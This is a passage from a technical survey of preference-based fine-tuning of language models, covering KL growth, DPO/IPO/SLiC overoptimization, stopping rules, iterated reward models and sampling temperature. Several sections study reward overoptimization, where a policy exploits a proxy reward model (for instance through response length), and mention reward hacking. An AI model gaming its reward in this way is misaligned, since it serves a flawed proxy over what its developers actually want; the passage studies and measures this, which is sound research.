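KL grows with the square of a small change, so its growth depends on whether successive updates point the same way. If each update shifts the earlier bell curve, which has a standard deviation of 1, by 0.01 in the same direction, the KL is 0.5 nats after 100 updates and 2 nats after 200. If each shift is instead left or right at random, most shifts cancel, and the average KL only doubles, from 0.005 nats after 100 updates to 0.01 after 200.

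Real updates contain both a common direction and noise. If the shift per update has mean m and variance v, and the noise is independent from one update to the next, the average KL after t updates is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}_t] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m^2 t^2 + v\,t).$$

The linear term is larger at first, and the quadratic term overtakes it after about v/m² updates, where m is the mean and v is the variance. With a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.01, this happens after about 100 updates.

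*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for the roughly quadratic growth in KL that Gao and colleagues saw without a penalty. The researchers tracked the probability that later checkpoints assigned to each token in a fixed set of texts written by the base model. For most tokens, a straight line over training steps explained about 80% of the variation in log-probability, and the tokens that changed most followed a line most closely. If log-probabilities change in proportion to the number of steps t, KL grows with t², at least while the changes are small. However, the rewards in these runs came from answer checkers, and a learned reward may produce less regular updates.

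KL cannot keep growing quadratically. In the earlier example where 10% of answers are good, it levels off at 2.30 nats. Clipping, a falling learning rate and a KL penalty all slow the growth sooner. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves that each update of an idealized penalized algorithm raises the KL of the next-token distribution by at most the maximum reward divided by the penalty coefficient. With a maximum reward of 1 and a coefficient of 0.05, the bound is 20 nats per update, which is too loose to predict the KL of a real run.

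### Direct alignment within one pass through the data

Rafailov and colleagues tracked quality during training with DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three act on the log-ratio gap h, but they behave differently once h exceeds 1/β.

| Method | Loss on one pair | Effect once h exceeds 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Keeps widening the gap, ever more weakly |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-\beta h)$ | Stops |
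| IPO | $(\beta h-1)^2$ | Pulls the gap back |

The 2024 experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model first learned to write summaries of Reddit posts by imitation. The researchers then trained it with each method at seven values of β, for one pass through the 92,000 comparisons, using RMSProp at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They saved checkpoints during training, sampled summaries for 256 held-out posts, and used GPT-4 Turbo to compare them with the human-written ones.

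For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with wide KL budgets often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept rising. That was about 180 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150. Small dips in these curves mean little, because a win rate measured on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

IPO ended at lower KL than the other methods for the same β and overoptimized less, with little or no overoptimization in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. This fits the table, since only IPO's loss narrows the gap when it grows too large. SLiC behaved much like DPO even though its loss stops widening the gap at 1/β, so the shape of the loss does not fully explain overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately.

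The researchers also fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues found for PPO in 2022, replacing the gold reward with the win rate. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the PPO curve. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they are not enough to determine which of the two curves direct alignment follows.

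Length was one of the features the models exploited. It explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for the smallest model and for runs with small KL budgets. Correcting for length changed the curve of win rate against KL but did not remove the overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that are absent from the dataset. Suppose one judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rated C. The DPO loss is equally low whether the policy splits its probability between A and B or gives nearly all of it to C. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The simulation shows that this shift can happen, but it doesn't measure how much of the decline in the summaries the shift caused.

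The same pattern appeared with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Anthropic's dialogue data. Mahadik and colleagues did not track how quality changes with KL in their Qwen3 experiments, so their results are not evidence for or against the pattern.

### Can a longer run replace a smaller β?

A stronger penalty slows the model's movement away from the reference model, and more updates extend it, so the two effects might cancel. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models to summarize with DPO, IPO, SLiC and three other losses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the data and served as the gold judge. They trained each model for 20,000 updates and evaluated it every 2,000, using different values of β and two learning rates across runs.

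In a plot of win rate against KL, points from runs with different β formed one curve that rose and then fell. Win rate peaked at about the same KL for all six losses, though at different values of β. However, DPO runs with β = 100 stayed so close to the supervised model that they struggled to reach the best win rate, while runs with β = 0.01 easily overshot the peak. The overlap between runs is a visual impression, based on 256 prompts from the training set.

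An idealized case shows when the exchange is exact. Suppose each update adds the reward, times the learning rate, to the log-probability of every response, and the penalty subtracts β times the current log-ratio at the same rate. Let T be the learning rate times the number of updates. For small steps, the policy is then

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{s\,r(x,y)}, \qquad s = \frac{1-e^{-\beta T}}{\beta}.$$

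Without a penalty, s equals T. Every run passes through the same series of policies, and β affects only the speed and the end point, s = 1/β. The table applies this to the example in which 10% of the reference policy's answers are good.

| β | Good answers if training never stops | T needed to reach 86% good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | Nearly 100% | 4.5 |
| 0.125 | 99.7% | 5.5 |
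| 0.25 | 86% | Comes ever closer but never arrives |
| 0.5 | 45% | Impossible |

A long run with a strong penalty and a short run with a weak one can reach the same target policy if both follow the same path and the strong penalty's optimum lies at or beyond the target on that path. A large learning rate can make the weakly penalized run overshoot the target between two checkpoints.

*Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar relationship between β and the learning rate in models that edit molecules to improve their properties. A higher learning rate led to larger improvements but made the edited molecules less similar to the originals. A larger β had the opposite effect, so both settings moved the model along the same trade-off. The study measured similarity between molecules, not KL.

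The DPO runs by Kruzhilov are the clearest counterexample. With SGD on the HelpSteer3 dataset, the run with β = 0.01 at first moved further from the reference than the run with β = 0.002, because its gradients were larger. The order reversed after the third pass through the data, and the run with β = 0.01 ended at 0.54 nats per token, compared with 0.83 for the run with β = 0.002. A researcher who stopped both runs early would have concluded that a larger β means more movement.

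Kruzhilov explains the reversal with a threshold τ, below which gradients are too weak to matter in the time available. Training on a pair effectively stops when its gradient, βσ(−βh), falls to τ, which gives

$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau.$$

The model hardly moves if β is below 2τ. It moves the most at β ≈ 4.6τ and less again for larger β. Longer training should lower τ, and with it the β that produces the most movement. Adam hides much of this effect, but it reappeared with a variant of Adam when β was very small.

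The loss alone can also be misleading when β is exchanged for learning rate. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared β = 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.001 with β = 0.02 at half that rate. The validation losses were nearly identical, because the DPO loss depends only on the product βh. But the KL differed by a factor of about 3, and win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points. A similar comparison on HelpSteer3 gave a tenfold difference in KL.

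Noise also makes real runs deviate from the idealized path. Without a penalty, a run accumulates random changes that do not improve the reward, while a penalty keeps reducing them. The reference resets in the previous section also produced different gold rewards at the same KL, which the idealized model rules out. Over a moderate range of β, the number of updates is a reasonable substitute for the penalty, but researchers have to check this by comparing KL and quality, since equal losses or step counts do not establish it.

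### Deciding when to stop

In an experiment with a gold reward, the right time to stop training is when that reward peaks. Ordinary training has no gold reward, so deciding when to stop requires another signal.

Stopping at a KL target is simple, but it requires knowing in advance how high KL can go before the reward model becomes unreliable. A run may also reach the target before it has converged. In standard RLHF runs in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), KL rose above its final level and then fell as training converged, so stopping the first time KL reached the target could have ended training too early.

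The training objective is a poor guide to model quality. Rafailov and colleagues found no strong link between win rate and either the loss or the share of preference pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the DPO setting with the lowest validation loss, it fell on average 62% of the way from the best setting to the worst on chat benchmarks. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it was the worst setting. Even among runs with the same β, the correlation between loss and overall benchmark scores ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size.

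Another candidate for choosing a checkpoint is the log-ratio of the chosen responses, which is negative when training has made them less likely than under the reference model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents and found that whether this log-ratio stayed positive indicated good checkpoints better than the margin or pair accuracy did, since a model can widen the margin while unlearning correct behaviour.

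Rafailov and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they studied summarization. Their reference model had already learned to imitate the chosen summaries, so these resembled its own samples. The average log-ratio over such samples is approximately −KL(reference ‖ trained), which is negative as soon as the policy changes. Win rates improved at first as the log-ratio fell, and declined only later. A rule that requires a positive log-ratio would have stopped those runs at the start, so whether the rule is useful depends on where the chosen responses come from.

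Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for unusual responses instead. They train a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, then fit a normal distribution to the lists for the supervised model's responses. A response counts as an outlier if less than 1% of that distribution lies at least as far from the center as it does. The share of outliers should therefore be about 1% at the start, and they treat a rise as a warning of overoptimization.

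In PPO runs with Llama 2 7B, stopping on this signal gave better results than training to the end or using a KL penalty tuned over eight values. However, the unregularized runs by Ackermann and colleagues in the previous section did worse than penalized ones even with early stopping, so the evidence on which control works better is mixed. Miao and colleagues validated the outlier test only against GPT-4's judgements of whether a response was repetitive, overcautious or off topic, so the test might miss a fluent but wrong answer.

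The most direct option is to test checkpoints on the tasks that matter. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a scheduler for training platforms that ends a job when its evaluation scores indicate overoptimization. In simulations, 98% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. The other rules tested, stopping at a fixed point in training and stopping when the loss levelled off, either ended far too many healthy jobs or had only half the recall. Real training curves may be noisier than the simulated ones.

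Early evaluations can also show which runs are worth continuing. Mahadik and colleagues ranked their settings after about 30% of training and again at the end. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.85 and 0.90 for models up to 4 billion parameters, but fell to 0.76 at 8 billion and 0.63 at 14 billion. An early ranking helps in choosing between settings, but can't be used to detect when a given run has passed its peak.

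Choosing the best checkpoint is a form of best-of-n selection, with the evaluation as the proxy. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured win rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 4.6 points better than it is, on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

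### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The number of training steps also matters for the reward model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) observe in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that a reward model's test loss can get worse after a single pass through the comparisons, and they attribute this to uneven data. Suppose response A is better than both B and C, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only one of A with C. With the reward gap of 1 in their example, C has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, further training raises C's score above A's without limit, because nothing in the data contradicts that result, and a policy optimized hard against this reward model ends up choosing C.

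Stopping reward model training early limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues instead soften the labels after each pass by moving them toward the model's current predictions. The prediction for a pair that appears only once is still close to 50%, so its label moves toward "no preference" and has less influence on training. Pairs that are compared often keep labels close to the true preference rates.

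New comparisons address a different problem, which is that the policy eventually writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and a new proxy reward model was trained on the labels. A 410-million-parameter Pythia policy was then trained against that proxy for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very small penalty of β = 0.0001.

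The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, though by less after the third. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high KL. Training the proxy on all comparisons collected so far worked best, but it also meant four times as much data by the last round. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons still clearly beat the first round, so fresh data helped even without a larger dataset.

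The starting point of each round mattered as much, and restarting from the supervised model was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered; their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues also started rounds from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. Results improved steadily with this method but remained worse than with restarting, and the most overoptimized runs did not recover.

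This complicates the earlier prediction from the PPO curve that fresh reward models should increase the gold reward at a given total distance. That prediction assumes the policy continues from round to round, and that version failed here. But it also assumes that each round covers only a short distance, whereas 6,000 steps with almost no penalty carried the policy well past its peak. Continuing from the previous policy improved the results in the reference resets by Ackermann and colleagues, which used much larger penalties and much shorter rounds. The length of each round may therefore matter more than whether the policy restarts.

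Repeated rounds also make the step count ambiguous. Four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps take 24,000 steps in total, whether the policy restarts from the supervised model each round or continues from the previous round. The restarted policy ends only 6,000 steps from the supervised model, while the continued one ends 24,000 steps away and begins its last round at a high KL. A paper on repeated rounds therefore needs to report the steps per round, the starting point of each round, and the KL from the original supervised model.

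## Sampling temperature

Online training also depends on how randomly the policy writes its responses, which the experimenter sets with a sampling temperature T. At each position, a language model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. Temperature divides these scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} \propto p(v)^{1/T},$$

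where p is the distribution at T = 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, and a temperature of 1.2 changes them to 0.47, 0.31 and 0.22. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the likeliest token, which is known as greedy decoding.

### Three meanings of one word

The rollout temperature applies to responses generated during training, so it affects what the model learns. The evaluation temperature applies when someone tests or uses the finished model, so it changes the model's outputs but not its weights.

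The third meaning of "temperature" is the penalty coefficient β. *SP^2DPO* (2026) calls β a "global temperature", and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls its inverse the "inverse temperature". The name comes from the formula for the optimal policy, in which β divides the reward as T divides the logits. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) varies the sampling temperature in one experiment and a "temperature parameter" β in the next.

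Lowering the sampling temperature can have the opposite effect to lowering β. Suppose the reference policy gives response A a probability of 30% and B 70%, and A's reward is higher by 0.5. With β = 1, the optimal policy chooses A 41% of the time. Halving β raises this to 54%, because the reward counts for more. Halving the sampling temperature instead lowers it from 41% to 33%, because this shifts probability toward the more likely response, which is still B.

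The λ in soft best-of-n is another kind of temperature, since it sets how strictly the reward model selects among finished candidates. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that an intermediate value works best in a simplified model, because very strict selection amplifies errors in the reward.

### KL without a reward

Changing the temperature creates KL divergence from the original output distribution, even though no reward is involved. For the three tokens above, cooling to 0.7 produces a KL of 0.0116 nats per token. Over a 200-token response in which every position has this same distribution, the total is 2.3 nats, about the same as best-of-26. Best-of-26 picks a response that the proxy scores above a fresh sample up to 96% of the time, whereas cooling at the same KL may raise the reward, lower it or leave it unchanged.

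For small changes, the cost per token is roughly

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{T}-1\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p}\big[\log p(v)\big].$$

The variance is zero when the model is certain of the next token or when all possible tokens are equally likely. The same temperature therefore produces different amounts of KL on different models and prompts, and the amount can change during training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Let it Calm* that among all distributions at a given KL from the original, the tempered one has the highest entropy. Raising the temperature therefore adds less KL than any other way of making sampling equally varied.

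Greedy decoding produces a much larger KL divergence. In the three-token example, the divergence is log 2 = 0.69 nats per token, or 139 nats over 200 tokens. Each point on a plot that pairs win rates from greedy decoding with KL estimated at temperature 1 therefore combines measurements of two different policies.

### What rollout temperature changes in training

Temperature has the largest effect on rare responses. Suppose the policy gives one response a probability of 1% and another 99%, and temperature rescales the probabilities of whole responses, not of individual tokens. The table shows how often the policy produces the rare response at each temperature.

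| Temperature | Probability of the rare response | Chance that a group of 8 samples contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 1.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 15.8% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 30.6% |

Sampling temperature matters for methods such as GRPO, which learn from differences in reward within a group of answers. As *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) explains, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong provides little to learn from. If the only correct response is rare, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 can make a group with both right and wrong answers about four times as likely.

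A learned reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score, so almost every group produces an update. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, a group with scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51 produces the same advantages as one with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1. At a low temperature, the responses may be so similar that their scores differ mostly because of noise, which GRPO then amplifies.

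Cooler sampling can also make a policy lose variety faster, because training repeatedly reinforces responses that the policy already favors. Chen and colleagues derive a related effect for IPO. If both responses in each pair come from a sampling distribution μ, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij}\Big),$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j. Suppose A has a reward 1 higher than B, and C is a bad response with a reward 5 lower than B. With β = 0.1, training widens the log-ratio gap between A and B by 1.55 nats if the sampler draws all three equally often, but by 2.20 nats if only 5% of draws are C. Both A and B nearly always beat C, so comparisons with C do little to separate them. Chen and colleagues did not vary the temperature, but cooling should have this effect when the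 policy already favors better responses.

The effect can build up when each round's policy generates the next round's training data. Chen and colleagues simulated this on 4,924 small preference tables built from human ratings. Entropy fell close to zero when they combined a weak penalty with mostly on-policy sampling, or when the reference closely followed the current policy. The simulations iterated the formula rather than training language models. DPO's optimum would not depend on the sampling distribution if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data were unlimited, but real data meet neither condition.

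The effect of rollout temperature on optimization pressure depends on how often the policy already produces the responses with the highest proxy scores. If those responses are rare, a higher temperature helps training find them and can push the policy further. If they are already common, a lower temperature makes them a larger share of the training samples and can raise their probability faster, until the groups of sampled responses become too uniform to learn from.

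### Updates that assume another temperature

Sampling a policy at T = 1.2 gives a different distribution from sampling it at T = 1. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) points out that if the update ignores this difference, the training objective averages over the wrong distribution. Training code can handle the difference in several ways, and the choice determines the temperature's effect.

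| Probabilities used in the update | Policy being improved | Effect of rollout temperature |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no correction | Neither policy exactly | Changes the direction of the average update |
| T = 1, with importance weights | The policy at T = 1 | Changes only the noise |
| The rollout temperature | The tempered policy | Changes which policy the model learns |

If only the rare response in the earlier table has a reward of 1, an uncorrected policy gradient raises that response's logit about 4.3 times as fast at a sampling temperature of 1.5 as at 1. Importance weighting multiplies each sample by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. The rare response's weight is 0.01/0.045 = 0.22, which cancels the speedup.

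The correction gets noisy for long responses because it multiplies the weights of all the tokens. If every position has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the sampler uses T = 1.2, exact weights reduce the effective number of samples by about half at 200 tokens and by 97.5% at 1,000 tokens. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) shows that gradient variance can become large when the temperature is far from 1, and reports surges in gradient size and in the share of clipped updates.

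Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with a method that starts each response at a temperature of 1.2 and lowers it as the response gets longer. They capped the importance weights, which reduces noise but introduces some bias. On mathematics problems, the method without weights found a correct answer within 16 attempts more often than fixed temperatures did, but it needed the weights to keep the worst of the 16 attempts good.

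Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, causes a similar mismatch. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) analyzes a method that samples from a truncated reference policy but scores the responses with the full policy. The resulting error in the normalizing constant Z can be positive or negative, and drawing more samples does not remove it.

### Experiments with checkable answers

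Most temperature experiments use mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In *T1*, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B to reason at length. They generally sampled 64 responses per problem, and they added a bonus for entropy and a penalty for repetitive or garbled text. They varied the rollout temperature and used top-p sampling at 0.95.

| Rollout temperature | MATH500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
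|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2% | 10.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.9 | 78.2% | 19.1% | 32.0% |
| 1.1 | 84.6% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| 1.2 | 86.4% | 29.3% | 38.6% |
| 1.3 | 84.6% | 24.3% | 36.4% |

Training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model that starts repeating itself at a low temperature rarely samples a coherent answer that could help it recover. They also tried min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are very unlikely compared with the top one. At a temperature of 1.2, min-p sampling reduced the AIME score from 29.3% to 11.5% and made collapse more likely.

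The collapse at low temperatures is not universal. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO and obtained these average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Rollout temperature | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 38.5% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 39.6% |
| Cooling from 1.2 to 0.1 within each response | 29.4% | 39.7% |
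| Learned, one value per response | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| Learned, token by token | 30.5% | 40.9% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which adds a small network to the language model. At each token, the network takes the model's internal state as input and either keeps the current temperature or sets a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. The same reward trains the network and the language model. The network learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations. The policy's entropy fell more slowly than under standard GRPO.

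However, each model in this comparison also used its own temperature strategy at evaluation, so the table mixes the effect of temperature on learning with its effect on the final answers. The advantage over the best alternative is also only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

The row with one learned value per response shows the results for the method from *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026), which did worse here than a fixed temperature of 1.2. That paper trained models at fixed temperatures of 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5 and calculated the temperature at which each sampled response would have been most likely. This temperature was well below 1.5 for most responses sampled at 1.5, and well above 0.9 for most responses sampled at 0.9. It also clustered around different values for responses with above-average rewards than for the rest.

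The best temperature may also change during a run. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) warns that the ranking of temperatures can flip as training progresses, and proposes sampling each prompt at several temperatures. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), higher temperatures worked better both early and late in a long training run, but the researchers caution that this may depend on the model.

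The mechanics of sampling carry over to preference training because they don't depend on where the reward comes from, but the advice to sample at a high temperature may not. When a program checks the answers, a rare response with a high reward is usually a correct solution worth learning. With a learned reward, it may be a response that the reward model overrates, and sampling at a higher temperature produces such responses sooner.

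### Experiments with preferences

Temperature sweeps with preference data are scarce. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports one with Mistral 7B over three rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model ranked them to form new preference pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge compared the final models on AlpacaEval 2.

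Above a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature led to better models. Jin and colleagues attribute this to harder negatives, which are rejected responses good enough to be difficult to tell from the chosen ones. At much lower temperatures, the responses became too similar and quality fell. For their main experiments, they searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 1.0 for a Mistral base model and 0.8 for the instruction-tuned version. Both are below the 1.2 that worked best in *T1* and fall in the range where *T1*'s runs often collapsed.

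The sweep compared the models' final quality, not how gold reward changed with KL, so it doesn't establish which temperature causes more overoptimization. The pairs also stay fixed during a round of training, so a bad batch of samples is less likely than in reinforcement learning to make the model produce more bad samples.

Mixing samples from several sources may be safer than relying on one temperature. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work on chatbots recommended sampling from model variants with different temperatures or amounts of training. In its own experiments with iterative DPO on mathematics, a mixture of samples did considerably better than samples from the current policy alone.

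### Temperature at evaluation

The measured benefit of training can depend heavily on the evaluation temperature. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at a rollout temperature of 1.0 and tested it on MATH500 at several temperatures.

| Evaluation temperature | Base model | After GRPO | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
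| 0.1 | 52.4% | 66.8% | 14.4 |
| 0.6 | 46.8% | 68.4% | 21.6 |
| 1.0 | 32.8% | 73.8% | 41.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0 |

At a temperature of 1.0, training appears to add 41 points. The gain is 21.4 points when each model uses its best temperature in the table. Lowering the base model's temperature therefore gives about half of the apparent benefit without any training, although the base model also used a different prompt.

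High temperatures can also expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. The same study compared GRPO with a variant that penalizes drift in the probabilities the model assigns to the training prompts. At a temperature of 1.0, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 81.2%, and one trained with the variant scored 83.6%. At 1.5, the GRPO model scored 25.2% and the other 80.8%. In a 1,000-step run, GRPO's accuracy dropped at high evaluation temperatures after about 400 steps, and later at all temperatures. Testing at a high temperature might therefore give early warning that a run is failing.

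The evaluation temperature also affects comparisons between preference-training methods. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that its method, RPO, led DPO by 6.3 points with greedy decoding, 1.8 points at a temperature of 0.3, and 2.7 points at 0.7. DPO's score varied by about 2 points across these temperatures, compared with almost 14 points when β rose from 0.1 to 0.8. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, the new method did best with greedy decoding, and its performance declined as the temperature rose.

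### Tempering the reference model

A policy can combine a change of temperature with a reward. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where α is an inverse temperature for the reference model. At α = 1 this is the usual optimum under a KL penalty. A larger α favors responses the reference already finds likely, and α = 0 ignores the reference's preferences entirely.

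The exponent α applies to whole responses, whereas ordinary sampling applies temperature to each token, so the results differ. In the earlier two-token example, a token-level temperature of 0.5 gives Yes a probability of 94%, but squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives it 96%, because Yes usually leads to one very likely response.

Tempering the reference model cannot improve the frontier between proxy reward and KL, because the usual optimum already gives the highest proxy reward at each KL. Tempering can still improve the gold reward if the reference model's probabilities contain information about quality that the proxy lacks.

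Training can produce the same kind of distribution. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits the KL penalty into a bonus for entropy, with weight a, and a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference, with weight β. The optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/a}e^{r/a}$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and 60% of people prefer the first. Under the usual penalty with a = β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the first response 98% of the time. Raising a to 1 lowers this to 60%, which matches the population. The sharper policy is useful if the other 40% of judgements are mistakes, but otherwise it hides a real difference of opinion. The best results came from values of a between these two settings.

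*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses a tempered reference with and without a task reward to separate the effect of the reward from that of sharpening. This control is useful for testing any claim that a reward improved a model, because some of the improvement may come from sharpening alone.

Wang and colleagues approximate their distribution at inference with a form of soft best-of-n that selects each candidate with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha-1}e^{r/\beta}$. They set the weights using a small calibration set with gold rewards, which can reduce or even reverse the weight on a misleading proxy. In tests on science questions with images and on school mathematics, where the gold reward was a correct answer, calibration made selection more robust to reward hacking. For open-ended responses, the method would need trusted judgements on a sample of candidates, as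 choosing n or λ does.

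## Comparing training methods at equal KL

With the same β, number of updates or rollout temperature, two training methods can move a model very different distances from the reference policy, so researchers usually compare methods at equal KL from that policy. They train models with each method at several settings, measure KL and quality at a series of checkpoints, and plot quality against KL. They judge the method with the higher curve (the better reward–KL frontier) to be better.

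Studies differ in what each point on these plots represents. Some plot every checkpoint of a run, so a curve follows one policy through training. Others plot only the final policy from each run, so a curve connects runs with different β. A run with a weak KL penalty may pass 5 nats early in training, while a run with a strong penalty settles there after thousands of updates. The experiments with reference resets showed that policies at the same KL can differ in gold reward, so the two kinds of curve need not agree.

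If the vertical axis shows the reward that the method trains on, the optimal policies for different β give the highest reward achievable at each KL, and the plot measures how close each optimizer comes to it. Only a separate gold score can reveal overoptimization.

### Four ways for a curve to be better

Suppose two methods have these gold win rates (the numbers are invented):

| KL (nats) | Method A | Method B |
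|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 56% |
| 10 | 70% | 60% |
| 20 | 64% | 66% |
| 40 | 52% | 65% |
| 80 | 40% | 62% |

| Claim | Better method |
|---|---|
| Higher peak | A (70% against 66%) |
| Less KL for the same quality | A (reaches 60% at 5 nats, against 10) |
| Later peak | B (20 nats, against 10) |
| Slower decline | B (loses 4 points when KL is four times its value at the peak, against 18) |

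Method A scores 10 points higher than B at exactly 10 nats but 13 points lower at exactly 40. If KL is instead an upper limit, A is better at every limit in the table, because a developer who allows up to 40 nats can stop A at 10 and keep its 70%. But finding that peak requires a reliable gold score. Without one, B is the safer choice, since training it too far lowers its score only slightly.

### DPO and PPO in opposite orders

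The frontier in *Direct Preference Optimization* comes from a small task in which GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preference labels and the final score. The researchers did 22 training runs across six methods, including the sweeps of target KL for PPO and β for DPO described earlier, and evaluated the policy after every 100 training steps. DPO had a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL.

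DPO even beat PPO runs that trained directly on the classifier's score. Since these runs had the correct reward, their shortfall must come from the optimizer. The experiment therefore supports one of the four claims, that DPO needed less KL for the same reward. It provides little evidence about overoptimization, because the labels contained no mistakes and the plotted score was the true reward. Each method also had fewer than four runs on average.

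Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, ranked PPO above DPO in KL efficiency. Their method, P3O, draws two responses to each prompt and bases the update on the difference between their rewards. They tested it on Reddit summaries with a 6-billion-parameter policy, and on Anthropic's dialogue data with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. P3O had the best reward-KL frontier. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, but at a higher KL.

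The two studies used the name DPO for different methods. Wu and colleagues ran an online version, which samples new pairs from the policy and labels them with a reward model. They plotted the same reward model's score on the vertical axis, so their plots cannot show overoptimization.

For a comparison on dialogue, they took the checkpoint with the highest reward from each method. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their figures:

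| | P3O | Online DPO | PPO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | −0.302 | −0.298 | −0.613 | −1.195 |
| KL per response (nats) | 9.83 | 12.01 | 7.02 | 0 |
| Mean length (tokens) | 80 | 89 | 109 | 113 |
| Reward gain per nat | 0.091 | 0.075 | 0.083 | |
| Reward gain divided by √KL | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | |

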